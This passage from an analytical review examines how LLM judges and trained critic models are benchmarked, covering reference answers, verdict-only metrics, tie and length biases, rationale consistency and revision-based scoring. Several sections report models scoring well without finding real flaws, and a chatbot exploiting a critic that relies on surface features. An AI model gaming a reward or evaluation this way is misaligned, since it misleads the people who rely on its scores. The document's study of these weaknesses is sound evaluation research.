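On this task, references helped small judges more than large ones. The six judges with at most 9 billion parameters gained 5.2 points on average, while the two with at least 70 billion gained 0.8, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 11.5 to 7.1 points. The gain follows a judge's initial accuracy more closely than its size, since Mistral Nemo was weak for a 12-billion-parameter model and gained the most, while the two Gemma models gained about the same.

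Shi and colleagues write that, for every model, their method significantly improved on judging without a reference. But in their own figures, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen got worse, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama's gain was too small to be significant.

The prompt also accounts for some of the larger gains they report. They measure Llama 3 8B's gain of about 17 points from its score of 60.1 with an older prompt. Their own prompt without a reference had already raised the score to 72.3, so the reference and its accompanying instructions added only 5.2 points. Adding GPT-4o's references to the older prompt, with little instruction on how to use them, raised the 11 judges' average score by just 1.7 points.

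In another version, Shi and colleagues told the judges only to pick the answer more similar to the reference, which is close to pure difference-spotting. Average accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 73.7% without a reference and 79.1% with the full instructions, so an ordinary judge can get most of the benefit by matching. GPT-4o, however, was less accurate when matching against its own references (84.6%) than when judging without any (86.8%). A strong judge can recognise a good answer that looks unlike the reference, but instructions to match prevent it from using that ability.

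GPT-4o gained less than a point from its own references even with the full instructions, presumably because they gave it little new information. To see whether better references would help, a co-author revised GPT-4o's references for 23 of the 319 pairs in LLMBar's adversarial sets, without seeing the answers under review. GPT-4o's accuracy on the 319 pairs rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and three other judges, each of undisclosed size or with at least 70 billion parameters, gained 1.8 to 1.9 points. GPT-4o had misjudged all 23 pairs, so its own score could hardly have fallen. The other judges' gains are better evidence that strong models can also use a good reference.

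References may help a critic for reasons other than the knowledge they contain. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 71.0% on four of the datasets without a reference, 73.5% with references from GPT-4o and 73.1% with references from Tulu 2, an older model of the same size. Some of the gain probably comes from having any example of a reasonable answer, or from the different instructions. Tulu's references made almost no difference for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

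None of these judges was a trained critic, but their results show why a critic tested with reference answers should be compared with an untrained baseline that also gets them. With a reference, Gemma 2 9B scored 85.7%, about the same as the 70-billion-parameter Llama without one. If Gemma had also had critique training, a reader could easily credit the training alone for matching the larger model, even though GPT-4o's reference answers had helped.

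### Judges that disagree with the reference

A judge can also fail to follow a reference in its prompt. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 general models mark short factual answers as correct or incorrect according to a reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong one, either an unrelated answer of the same type or a plausible mistake written by GPT-5. The judges were supposed to follow the reference even when it was wrong. For example, for the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, the reference "Shere Khan" was replaced with "Bing Russell", so the judges were supposed to mark "Bing Russell" as correct.

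The table shows accuracy on questions from NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Half of the answers matched the reference and half did not.

| Judge | Correct reference, unrelated wrong answers | Correct reference, plausible wrong answers | Unrelated wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 98.2 | 95.2 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 98.0 | 96.2 | 74.3 | 95.1 |
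| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 95.6 | 81.6 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 93.9 | 91.6 | 69.8 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4o | 96.5 | 96.9 | 59.2 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 99.5 | 95.7 | 98.3 |

Given correct references and obviously wrong answers, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model judged as well as GPT-5 without needing to know the answers. When Lee and colleagues asked it the same 1,000 questions, its answers disagreed with the references on 412 of them. Some of these disagreements may come from outdated or disputed references, as GPT-5 also disagreed on 351. But a judge that relied on its own answers could hardly have reached 98%, so Qwen must have relied heavily on the references.

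Plausible wrong answers made the task harder for some of the small models. Even with the correct answer in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 36% of them, while GPT-5 accepted fewer than 1%. So even a test with references can separate small judges from large ones if the wrong answers are close enough to the right ones. A benchmark whose wrong answers are obvious will make a small critic look equal to a large model.

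Wrong references can reverse the ranking. With unrelated references, GPT-4o fell 15 points behind the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, mainly because it accepted only 27% of the answers that matched the reference. Lee and colleagues trace this to the judge's own knowledge. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan. When the researchers chose wrong references that agreed with a judge's existing beliefs, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared.

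They conclude that larger models are just as vulnerable. This holds within the Llama and Qwen families, but GPT-5 lost only 2.8 points. The version of Qwen 3 30B that reasons at length lost 7.2 points, compared with 28.9 for the ordinary version. Training a model to reason seems to help it follow a reference it disagrees with. However, telling GPT-4o to reason step by step made the problem slightly worse when the reference was unrelated. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference cut GPT-4o's loss from 37.3 to 22.5 points.

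Benchmarks contain some wrong references by accident, as with the GSM8K problem about apples. A general model that spots the mistake loses a point, while a critic that only compares the answer with the reference keeps it. Critique training could widen this difference, because a critic trained on references that are nearly always right learns to rely on them. However, Lee and colleagues did not test trained critics, and the small general models also rejected many wrong references. Someone looking for errors in an answer key would prefer the model that flags them.

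### Trained and untrained models on Feedback Bench

Feedback Bench, the test made along with Prometheus, still serves as an independent test for newer critics. Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGen*, trained small Qwen models on about 1.2 million judgements written by GPT-5. For each question and answer, one model writes marking criteria, and a second gives a grade, a reason, a suggested change and a revised answer. On Feedback Bench, the second model used the benchmark's own rubrics and references. Its results there, as correlations with the intended grades, were as follows:

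| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.678 | 0.680 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.737 | 0.745 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained as a critic | 0.756 | 0.761 |

Training raised the Pearson correlation by 0.004. Du and colleagues call the improvement modest but consistent, since Spearman's correlation and a third measure also went up. All three measures use the same grades, so their agreement adds little. For a test of 1,000 items, the standard error of a correlation r is roughly

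(1 − r²) / √1000

which is 0.014 at r = 0.75. Grading the same items with both models makes the uncertainty of the difference smaller, but Du and colleagues report no interval, and a gain of 0.004 could easily be chance.

On Du and colleagues' own test, which had no reference answers, training raised the same model's score from 0.636 to 0.952. The untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 0.810 and GPT-5 scored 0.921. The references on Feedback Bench may have made critique training unnecessary, but it is also possible that most of the gain on their own test would not carry over to other tests, because its items came from the same process as the training data and GPT-5 wrote the labels. To separate these explanations, they would have needed to run both versions of the model on Feedback Bench without the references.

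The test still separates some models. Mistral 7B scored 0.07 below the untrained Qwen of the same size, and in 2023 the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored only 0.441 on the familiar rubrics. But the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen now matches the 0.742 to 0.753 that earlier papers reported for GPT-4, though different teams ran the tests. If a trained critic matches those GPT-4 scores on Feedback Bench, that is therefore not evidence that critique training helped, because an ordinary small model can do the same. The benchmark might still separate today's large models from small ones, but Du and colleagues tested none with more than 7 billion parameters on it.

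### Tasks with and without a reference

One defence of these tests is that many real tasks come with reference answers. A teacher marking a maths exam has the solutions, and a company checking a support chatbot may have approved answers to common questions. For these users, a test without references would measure an ability they do not need and make the large model look more useful to them than it is. Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that a small model is often enough for marking short factual answers. They are weaker support for critique training, since the small models in that study had none.

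References are also available when training a chatbot, and there they can replace critique training. Shi and colleagues collected answers from DeepSeek's V3 model to 60,000 prompts for about $40 and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them. The fine-tuned Llama then wrote five new answers to each prompt and compared all ten pairs of them itself, with DeepSeek's answer as the reference. Further training taught it to prefer the best of the five to the worst. The table shows how the resulting chatbot's scores on two benchmarks varied with which model judged the pairs.

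| Judge during training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama itself, without references | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| Llama itself, with references | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters | 73.9 | 58.6 |

With reference answers, the model not trained as a judge was about as useful as the trained reward model. A team with good reference answers might not need to train a critic.

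None of this helps with answers that nobody can yet check, such as a new proof or a long program from a model more capable than its reviewers. A trustworthy reference requires someone to have already solved the problem. The critic can write its own reference first, but in Shi and colleagues' experiments this raised the average accuracy of the 11 judges by only 1.0 point over the older prompt. A stronger model can write the reference, unless the strongest available model wrote the answer under review. If that model also writes the reference, it may repeat its mistake. In the bakery example, the reference would then also be 167, and a critic that only compares the two numbers would pass the answer.

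## Scores that reward agreement with a verdict

A critic without a reference answer has to look for the error itself, but it can still give the right verdict without finding it. The bakery solution from the previous section claims that 14 × 12 is 158 and that the bakery therefore baked 158 + 9 = 167 rolls. Suppose three critics review it:

- The careful critic writes that 14 × 12 is 168 and ends with "wrong".
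- The mistaken critic writes that the nine left-over rolls should be subtracted and ends with "wrong".
- The constant critic writes "wrong" about every answer it sees.

A benchmark that scores only the verdict gives all three full marks. Anyone who followed the mistaken critic's advice would arrive at 149 rolls, even further from the correct 177.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a working system in which the judge's reason for rejecting a text becomes the instruction for rewriting it. A correct rejection with a false reason therefore misleads the rewriter, so a second model compares the judge's reason with a person's, even when both rejected the text. On 300 pairs of reasons, this model and trained human raters agreed 98.6% of the time on whether the two reasons matched.

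### The critic that always says "wrong"

A critic that calls every answer wrong gets an F1 of 68.1 on the benchmark of Lin and colleagues, where 51.63% of the answers are wrong. Of the 17 models tested, only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 ever scored higher, and GPT-3.5 did so with only one of its three prompts. Auto-J scored 2.8 points lower than this constant critic, and UltraCM scored 7.0 points lower.

The paper hides this problem by comparing every model with a random baseline of 50.80, which puts Auto-J 14.5 points above chance. If a critic flags a random share q of the answers, its precision is the share of answers that are wrong, 0.5163, and its recall is q:

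F1 = 2 × 0.5163 × q / (0.5163 + q)

With q = 0.5, this gives exactly 50.80, so the paper's baseline is a critic that flips a coin. A critic that flags more answers at random scores higher, matching UltraCM's score when it flags about 75% of them and Auto-J's when it flags about 89%.

It is impossible to tell from F1 alone whether Auto-J's score came from frequent flagging. A critic with an F1 of 65.29 on these answers could have an accuracy of 73% if it flagged only a quarter of them and every flag was correct, or 48% if it flagged nearly all of them.

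Lin and colleagues chose F1 partly to guard against unequal numbers of right and wrong answers, which it does well when wrong answers are rare. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a critic that approves everything is 95% accurate, but its F1 is zero. But when about half the answers are wrong, F1 rewards a critic for flagging too many.

### Counting false alarms

*Balanced accuracy* removes the constant critic's advantage. It averages the share of wrong answers that the critic flags and the share of right answers that it passes. The constant critic flags every wrong answer and passes no right ones, so it gets 50%, the same as a coin flip. The table shows how four imaginary critics would score on Lin and colleagues' mix of answers.

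| Critic | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged (false alarms) | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 68.1 | 50% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50.8 | 50% |
| Strict | 90% | 50% | 76.0 | 70% |
| Cautious | 60% | 20% | 67.1 | 70% |

The cautious critic is clearly better than chance, yet its F1 is lower than the constant critic's. The strict and cautious critics have the same balanced accuracy, but the strict critic's F1 is 9 points higher.

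Whether the strict or the cautious critic is more useful depends on how common errors are. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong, the strict critic flags 9 of them along with 45 right answers, so 17% of its flags are correct. The cautious critic flags 6 wrong answers and 18 right ones, so 25% of its flags are correct. A benchmark that reports the false-alarm rate lets readers do this calculation for their own task.

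Balanced accuracy measures only verdicts, so a critic that accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one scores 100%, even if its reason for every rejection is false.

### When a tie is the safest verdict

A critic that always calls a tie can also score well when comparing two answers. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose the better answer or called a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. On safety, 94.6% of the choices were ties.

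A rule that always gives the most common human label for the language and criterion is right 66.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 68.8%, was the only one of the twelve general models Mikhailov and colleagues tested as judges that beat this rule. The others called too few ties. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore prefer *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each label, which is low for a rule that ignores two of the three labels. The rule's macro-F1 is 28.3, and nine of the twelve judges beat it.

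They tested no trained critics, but the result shows how training could inflate a critic's accuracy. A critic trained on labels with the same share of ties could learn when to call a tie without reading the answers, and would then exceed GPT-5's accuracy of 65.6%. A general model has no information about the share of ties unless the prompt gives it.

### Agreement with people's votes

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives the best-known figures for pairwise agreement, which are 85% between GPT-4 and human experts and 81% between the experts themselves. Both figures exclude ties, which raises them.

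The researchers showed the GPT-4 judge each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if its two verdicts differed. Suppose people have a clear preference on 100 pairs, and a judge picks their favourite in both orders on 60, picks the other answer in both orders on 10, and gives differing verdicts on 30. Its agreement with people is 60 out of 70, or 86%, if ties are left out, but 60% if they are counted as disagreements.

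In 2023, model judges often changed their verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed. On pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude v1 for 23.8%. These pairs were unusually close, so consistency would be higher on ordinary ones. But a score that leaves out ties never penalizes a judge for the pairs where its verdict depended on the order.

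Leaving out ties favours whichever critic contradicts itself more. It can also change the winner. The smaller Prometheus 2 critic beat the original Mistral model on MT-Bench when ties were left out, but lost to it when they were counted.

### Length and style as predictors of the vote

A critic can often predict people's votes from the length of the answers. In one of Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, people preferred the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons, so a program that always chose the longer answer would have agreed with them that often. The judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges picked it as better overall 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. When the lengths differed by less than a quarter, there was almost no gap between the judges and people. Longer answers often contain more useful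 information, so a preference for them is not always a bias.

The MT-Bench paper tested whether model judges prefer longer answers that add no content. The researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each judged the padded answer better in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. None of these models was a trained critic, so a preference for longer answers can arise without critique training.

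Style is also a good predictor when the two answers come from very different models. The Chat section of RewardBench has many such pairs. In the Chat Hard section, 419 of the 456 pairs come from LLMBar, where most of the wrong answers look better on the surface. Lambert and colleagues report these accuracies, with guessing at 50%:

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8 billion (reward model) | 96.9 | 76.8 |
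| Prometheus 2, built on Mixtral | 93.0 | 47.1 |
| Prometheus 2, built on Mistral 7B | 85.5 | 49.1 |
| Mixtral, without critique training | 95.0 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion, without critique training | 97.6 | 58.9 |

On the Chat section, the larger Prometheus 2 looks almost as good as a 70-billion-parameter general model. On Chat Hard, it is slightly worse than guessing and 17 points behind Mixtral, the model it started from. This suggests that its training strengthened a preference for polished answers. Part of the gap may instead be due to the scoring method, because Lambert and colleagues seem to have scored Mixtral from the probabilities it gives to the two answers, without asking it for a verdict. Training on preference data does not always have this effect, since ArmoRM also learned from such data and did much better than both general models.

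### JudgeBench, then and now

JudgeBench makes length nearly useless as a clue because a single model wrote both answers in each pair. The correct answers average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561. Tan and colleagues also count a contradiction between the two orders as a mistake, so critics can't benefit from it as they can on MT-Bench. These were some of the results in 2024 and early 2025:

| Judge | Kind | Score |
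|---|---|---|
| PandaLM, 7 billion | Trained critic | 13.1 |
| JudgeLM, 7 billion | Trained critic | 25.1 |
| Auto-J, 13 billion | Trained critic | 36.6 |
| Prometheus 2, built on Mixtral | Trained critic | 40.3 |
| Skywork critic, 70 billion | Trained critic | 57.4 |
| Skywork reward model, 27 billion | Trained critic, score only | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | General model | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 64.3 |
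| DeepSeek R1 | General model, long reasoning | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | General model, long reasoning | 80.9 |

The lowest scores have causes besides poor judgement. PandaLM called a tie in 479 of its 700 judgements, and JudgeLM contradicted itself on 60% of the pairs. Both could read only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of long answers. These are weaknesses in a critic, but they do not show how well the models can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

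The rule on contradictions also favours reward models, which score each answer separately and so cannot contradict themselves. Skywork built both a critic and a reward model from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The reward model scored 62.3, while the critic scored 53.4 and contradicted itself on 18.9% of the pairs. If each contradiction earns half a point for the order in which the verdict was right, the critic's score becomes

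53.4 + 18.9 / 2 = 62.9

and the 9-point gap disappears. The two models judge about equally well, and the scoring rule accounts for the whole difference.

By early 2026, the best trained critics had caught up with o3-mini. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compare their own critics with scores from other papers:

| Judge | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 30 billion, trained on verdicts and reasons | Trained critic | 82.0 |
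| Principles-Qwen, 32 billion | Trained critic | 81.4 |
| GRAM-R² | Trained critic | 81.0 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion | Trained critic | 78.8 |
| Qwen 3, 30 billion, trained on verdicts only | Trained critic | 75.7 |
| RewardAnything, 8 billion | Trained critic | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | General model, long reasoning | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | General model | 59.8 |

The best critic here beat o3-mini's earlier score by only four pairs out of 350. The newest general model in the comparison was about nine months old, which favours the trained critics. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro elsewhere in the paper but did not include them here. They also left out the untrained Qwen 3 models, so readers cannot tell from the table how much of the 82.0 came from critique training.

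### Correlation with a grade

When the verdict is a grade, a critic can rank answers perfectly and still miss every fault. Suppose three summaries of a report contain four, two and no wrong dates, and people grade them 3, 6 and 9. A critic that grades only on fluency gives them 5, 6 and 8. The order is the same, so the Spearman correlation is 1. This can happen when careless writers both get more dates wrong and write less fluently.

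CriticEval provides some evidence that correlation depends heavily on easy distinctions. The models that Lan and colleagues tested had an average correlation with human grades of 35.75 on all answers together, but only 20.6 to 23.1 within groups of answers of similar quality. Some drop is inevitable, because any correlation falls when the grades lie close together. But specific faults also matter more within such a group. Annotators classed 75% of errors in low-quality answers as obvious. In high-quality answers, they classed 20% as obvious and 48% as subtle. GPT-4 also gave the models' written critiques a lower average grade on high-quality answers (4.66) than on low-quality ones (5.14).

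A model's scores can correlate highly with human grades even if it writes no critique. The reward model UltraRM, which outputs a single number, had a slightly higher correlation with human grades than GPT-3.5 on one of CriticEval's two sets. UltraRM is therefore useful for grading, but an author could not learn from its score what to fix.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Wang and colleagues measured how often judges give the right verdict for reasons that people do not share. They took pairs of answers for which experts had chosen the better one and explained why, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. The judge lists its five main reasons before its verdict. Another model then matches these with the experts' points, using each reason at most once. *Rationale consistency* is the average, over all pairs, of

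matched points / experts' points

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred answer B. They noted that answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and went over the limit, and that B failed to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. Three of o3's reasons matched the experts' four points, so it scored 75%. o3-mini scored 0% because it praised B for its emoji, its clear labelling of each advertisement and its heading "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether A kept to the limit.

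Over the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash came close to Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy, but its rationale consistency was also much lower. This matters for the claim that a small critic can replace a large one, because in both cases the verdict score made a smaller model look nearly equal to a larger one from the same developer.

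Even the best judges scored only about 0.4. A judge gets no credit for a real flaw that the experts left out, and its five reasons can match at most five of the seven points that some pairs have, so this score does not mean that 60% of the reasons were false. The choice of matching model seems to matter little, since replacing Qwen with DeepSeek R1 hardly changed the results.

### What CriticEval's failure types add

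Lan and colleagues had people sort the failures in models' critiques into types. Most of these failures don't affect a verdict score:

| Failure in the critique | Effect on the verdict score |
|---|---|
| Misses some of the errors | None, if the critic still rejects the answer |
| Calls correct content wrong | None on a wrong answer; can cost a point on a right one |
| Contains errors of its own | None, unless they change the verdict |
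| Does not really compare the two answers | None, if the choice is right |
| Prefers the worse answer | Costs the point |

Lan and colleagues found that when models criticised a single answer, their most common failures were overlooking errors and giving poor suggestions for revision or none at all. When models compared two answers, the most common failure was the lack of a real comparison. A benchmark that scores only verdicts would therefore not detect these problems. The analysis pooled all the models, so it does not show whether trained critics have these problems more often than general models.

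A fluent explanation doesn't show that the verdict is right. In part of the PRIMEAPE study, two annotators for each language read judges' explanations without seeing the question or the answers, and said which verdict each explanation supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the explanation supported that verdict 87% of the time and the correct one only 2%. Checking that a critic's explanation fits its verdict would therefore miss most of its mistakes.

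### Do verdict scores favour trained critics?

Verdict scores could favour trained critics because fine-tuning can easily teach a critic how often to say "wrong" or "tie" and which surface features go with the better answer. Finding the flaw is much harder to learn, and a critic can score well on verdicts without doing it. Huang and colleagues came close to demonstrating this by showing that a small classifier that cannot write a critique nearly matched several trained critics on the critics' own tests.

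The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' training experiment. They trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning. One earned a reward for a correct verdict. The other earned a reward only if the verdict was correct, and a larger one the more of the experts' points it gave and the earlier it listed them. Both copies got about equally good at matching the experts' verdicts during training, but their reasons developed differently:

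| Model | Rationale consistency, general test | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Training on verdicts alone made the critic's reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, and comments about style alone also became more common. The critic would still have appeared to improve on a benchmark that counts only verdicts.

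The copy trained on both verdicts and reasons shows that this decline is avoidable. Its large gain on the general test is partly due to familiar material, because the test and the training data both come from HelpSteer3. On creative writing, which different annotators labelled, it scored only 0.014 above the untrained model but far above the copy trained on verdicts alone.

For some trained critics, the explanation cannot affect the verdict. JudgeLM writes its grades before its explanation, so Tan and colleagues stopped its output after 16 tokens. PandaLM also gives its verdict before its explanation.

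JudgeBench provides some evidence that trained critics learn more than surface features. Critics that had learned only those features should have no advantage on pairs without them, but Skywork's 8-billion-parameter critic beat the Llama model it started from by 12.6 points. Prometheus 2 also beat its base model, Mistral 7B, by 34.9 to 7.4, but much of that gain had little to do with finding flaws. The base model picked the first answer in 624 of 700 judgements and scored below the 25 expected from guessing independently in each order. Some of Skywork's gain may also come from greater consistency.

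Scoring only verdicts can also favour a general model. On CriticBench, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 67.64 when it gave only a verdict, just below the constant critic's 68.1. If it flagged most of the answers, F1 overstated its ability, as it may have done for Auto-J. The direction of the bias on CriticBench depends on which model flags more answers. The bias is more likely to favour the trained critic when a test has a typical style or share of ties that the critic could learn in training.

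### The case for verdict scores

Verdicts are easy to score, and anyone who runs the scoring program on the same outputs gets the same result. Scoring verdicts also avoids the bias that a second model can introduce when it grades the critiques, such as GPT-4's possible preference for its own style. Measuring rationale consistency requires detailed expert explanations and a model to match them, and Wang and colleagues see the need for human annotation as an obstacle to measuring it on a large scale.

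Correct verdicts also tend to come with better reasons. In PRIMEAPE, the judges' explanations covered 36 to 39% of the human annotator's reasoning when the verdict was right and 21 to 23% when it was wrong. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy and rationale consistency generally rose together. A large gap in verdict scores is therefore some evidence of a gap in critique ability, but a near tie between a small trained critic and a large general model is much weaker evidence that their critiques are equally good.

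A critic's reasons may matter even to users who need only its verdict, for example to choose the best of several answers or to train a chatbot. Wang and colleagues used each of their two trained critics to train a chatbot, and neither chatbot saw the critic's reasons. On a creative-writing benchmark, the chatbot trained by the critic that had learned only from verdicts scored 62.0, while the other scored 69.1. On a set of harder general prompts, the scores were closer, at 19.1 and 21.2, and the difference could be due to chance. They suggest that a chatbot can more easily exploit a critic that relies on surface features.

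A benchmark can fix part of the problem while still using verdicts. It can report the false-alarm rate and the score of a constant critic, since both can be computed from the labels and verdicts it already has. It can also require the critic to name the line with the first error, which a program can still check. In the bakery solution, the careful critic would name the multiplication and the mistaken critic the addition, so only the careful critic would score. The constant critic would have to guess the line. Naming the line works for step-by-step solutions in which someone has marked the first error, but it is harder to apply to an essay or a translation. It also doesn't test whether the critic finds the remaining errors.

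## Scoring critiques by the corrections they produce

A critique can also be tested by giving it to a *reviser*, a model or person that reads the question, the answer and the critique, then writes a new answer. The score is the share of new answers that are correct. In the bakery example, only the careful critic would lead the reviser to the correct total of 177 rolls, while the constant critic gives the reviser only a reason to try again.

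### RealCritic

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) scored critiques by the corrections they produced. They first checked how often a critique with the right verdict was still poor. Graduate students read critiques that Qwen 2.5 72B had written about maths solutions from the benchmark of Lin and colleagues. They judged about a third of the critiques with the right verdict to be of low quality.

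In RealCritic, the critic is also the reviser:

1. The critic checks a solution step by step and stops at the first error.
2. It explains the error and gives the number of the step.
3. It keeps the steps before the error and rewrites the rest. If it found no error, it repeats the original answer.
4. A program compares the final answer with the answer key.

The benchmark has eight tasks. Five are sets of maths problems, from school level (GSM8K) to olympiads (OlympiadBench), with MATH, College Math and Minerva Math in between. The other three are multiple-choice sets, mostly on science: ARC-Challenge, GPQA and MMLU-STEM. In *self-critique* the model reviews its own solution, and in *cross-critique* it reviews one of 2,093 solutions collected from other models. In the *iterative* setting, it redoes its analysis over several rounds. About half of the collected solutions are correct, so a critic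 that changed nothing would score about 50% in cross-critique.

The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over the eight tasks. The first column gives each model's score when it solves the same questions with no solution to review.

| Model | Solving alone | Self-critique | Cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
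| Qwen 2.5 Math, 72 billion | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

All six models are from 2024, and only o1-mini had been trained to reason at length. It had the best cross-critique score and was the only one that improved by reviewing its own work. The other five changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Over repeated rounds, Llama, Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 Math got steadily worse, while o1-mini kept its gains.

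o1-mini's overall gain from self-critique comes from two tasks on which it scored unusually low when solving alone. It scored 20.1% on College Math, where the other models scored 40 to 46%, and 68.1% on ARC-Challenge, where they scored at least 86.7%. These low scores may come from answers that the program could not read. On the other six tasks, reviewing its own work lowered o1-mini's score by 2.9 points on average. Its lead in cross-critique doesn't depend on these figures.

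Four of the six models score lower in cross-critique than when solving alone. Qwen 2.5 Math, for example, would have given more right answers if it had ignored the solution under review. Some solutions came from Qwen 2.5 72B, and Tang and colleagues preferred wrong solutions from the strongest available model. Qwen 2.5 72B therefore had to correct some of its own mistakes even in cross-critique, while GPT-4o and o1-mini did not.

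RealCritic did not test any trained critics. It would also be a poor test for a critic that can explain an error but has never learned to write full solutions, because the benchmark's score depends on both skills.

### Corrections on CriticEval

A separate reviser lets researchers change only the critique. Lan and colleagues had two models revise answers to CriticEval's maths and coding tasks, using critiques from three sources. The table shows the percentage of revised answers that matched the known result or passed the program tests.

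| Source of the critique | Llama 2 70B revises | InternLM2-20B revises |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 5.33 | 7.15 |
| InternLM2-20B | 12.47 | 10.33 |
| Human-annotated | 42.34 | 50.50 |

Llama 2 corrected 42.34% of answers with the human-annotated critiques, nearly eight times as many as with its own. The reviser was the same, so the difference must come from the critiques. But GPT-4 drafted the human-annotated critiques with access to the correct solutions, and some may reveal the correct result. A critic without the solutions can hardly be expected to match that rate. Llama 2 still failed to correct more than half of the answers, so it was not copying a correct result each time.

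It is less clear that InternLM2's critiques helped. Lan and colleagues report that the models they tested averaged 14.44% correct answers when revising without a critique, 13.01% with their own critiques and 43.66% with human-annotated ones. If Llama 2 is close to this average, it would have done about as well without InternLM2's critiques, and its own critiques made it worse. InternLM2 would still rank above Llama 2 as a critic, but neither would be useful.

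### Three new confounds

**The reviser may solve the problem alone.** Suppose a reviser would fix a share r of the wrong answers without help, and a critique lets it fix a share h of the rest. The share of fixed answers is then

r + (1 − r)h

If a good critic has h = 0.5 and a poor one has h = 0.1, a weak reviser with r = 0.1 fixes 55% of the answers with the good critic and 19% with the poor one. A strong reviser with r = 0.6 fixes 80% and 64%, so the gap shrinks from 36 to 16 points. A strong reviser therefore raises the worse critic's score more, whether that critic is the trained one or the general model. The control is a condition in which the reviser gets a second attempt without a critique. Comparing the result with the first answer alone would credit the critic with whatever the reviser gains by trying again.

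**The critic may supply its own answer.** A critic that writes "the answer is 177" can score well without finding the faulty multiplication, as long as the reviser copies the answer. This usually favours the large general model, which can solve more problems, but it can favour a critic trained on the same kind of problem. The control is to measure how often the critic solves the same questions itself. If the revised answers are right no more often than the critic's own, the critiques may only be passing on those answers.

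Tang and colleagues checked for this in another way, by prompting a model to look for critics that solve the problem first and criticise afterwards. In a manual review of 100 critiques, 98 followed the required procedure. This shows that the text was in the right order, but a model that reasons at length can solve the problem before it starts writing its critique.

A critic trained with a particular reviser can adapt to that reviser's habits, such as giving up too early. This gives it an advantage over a general model that was not trained with that reviser. Testing the critic with revisers that were not used in its training controls for this.

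### A 7-billion critic with a 72-billion reviser

The Critique-RL results described earlier came from critics and revisers of the same size. Xi and colleagues also paired their 7-billion-parameter critic with two other revisers: the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Imitation" is a critic of the same size that learned only by copying written critiques.

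| Reviser | Test | First answer | With the imitation critic | With Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | MATH-500 | 79.14 | 79.20 | 80.34 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | TheoremQA | 21.38 | 21.63 | 23.50 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen, 7 billion | MATH-500 | 84.60 | 85.60 | 86.60 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen, 7 billion | TheoremQA | 21.63 | 29.75 | 30.38 |

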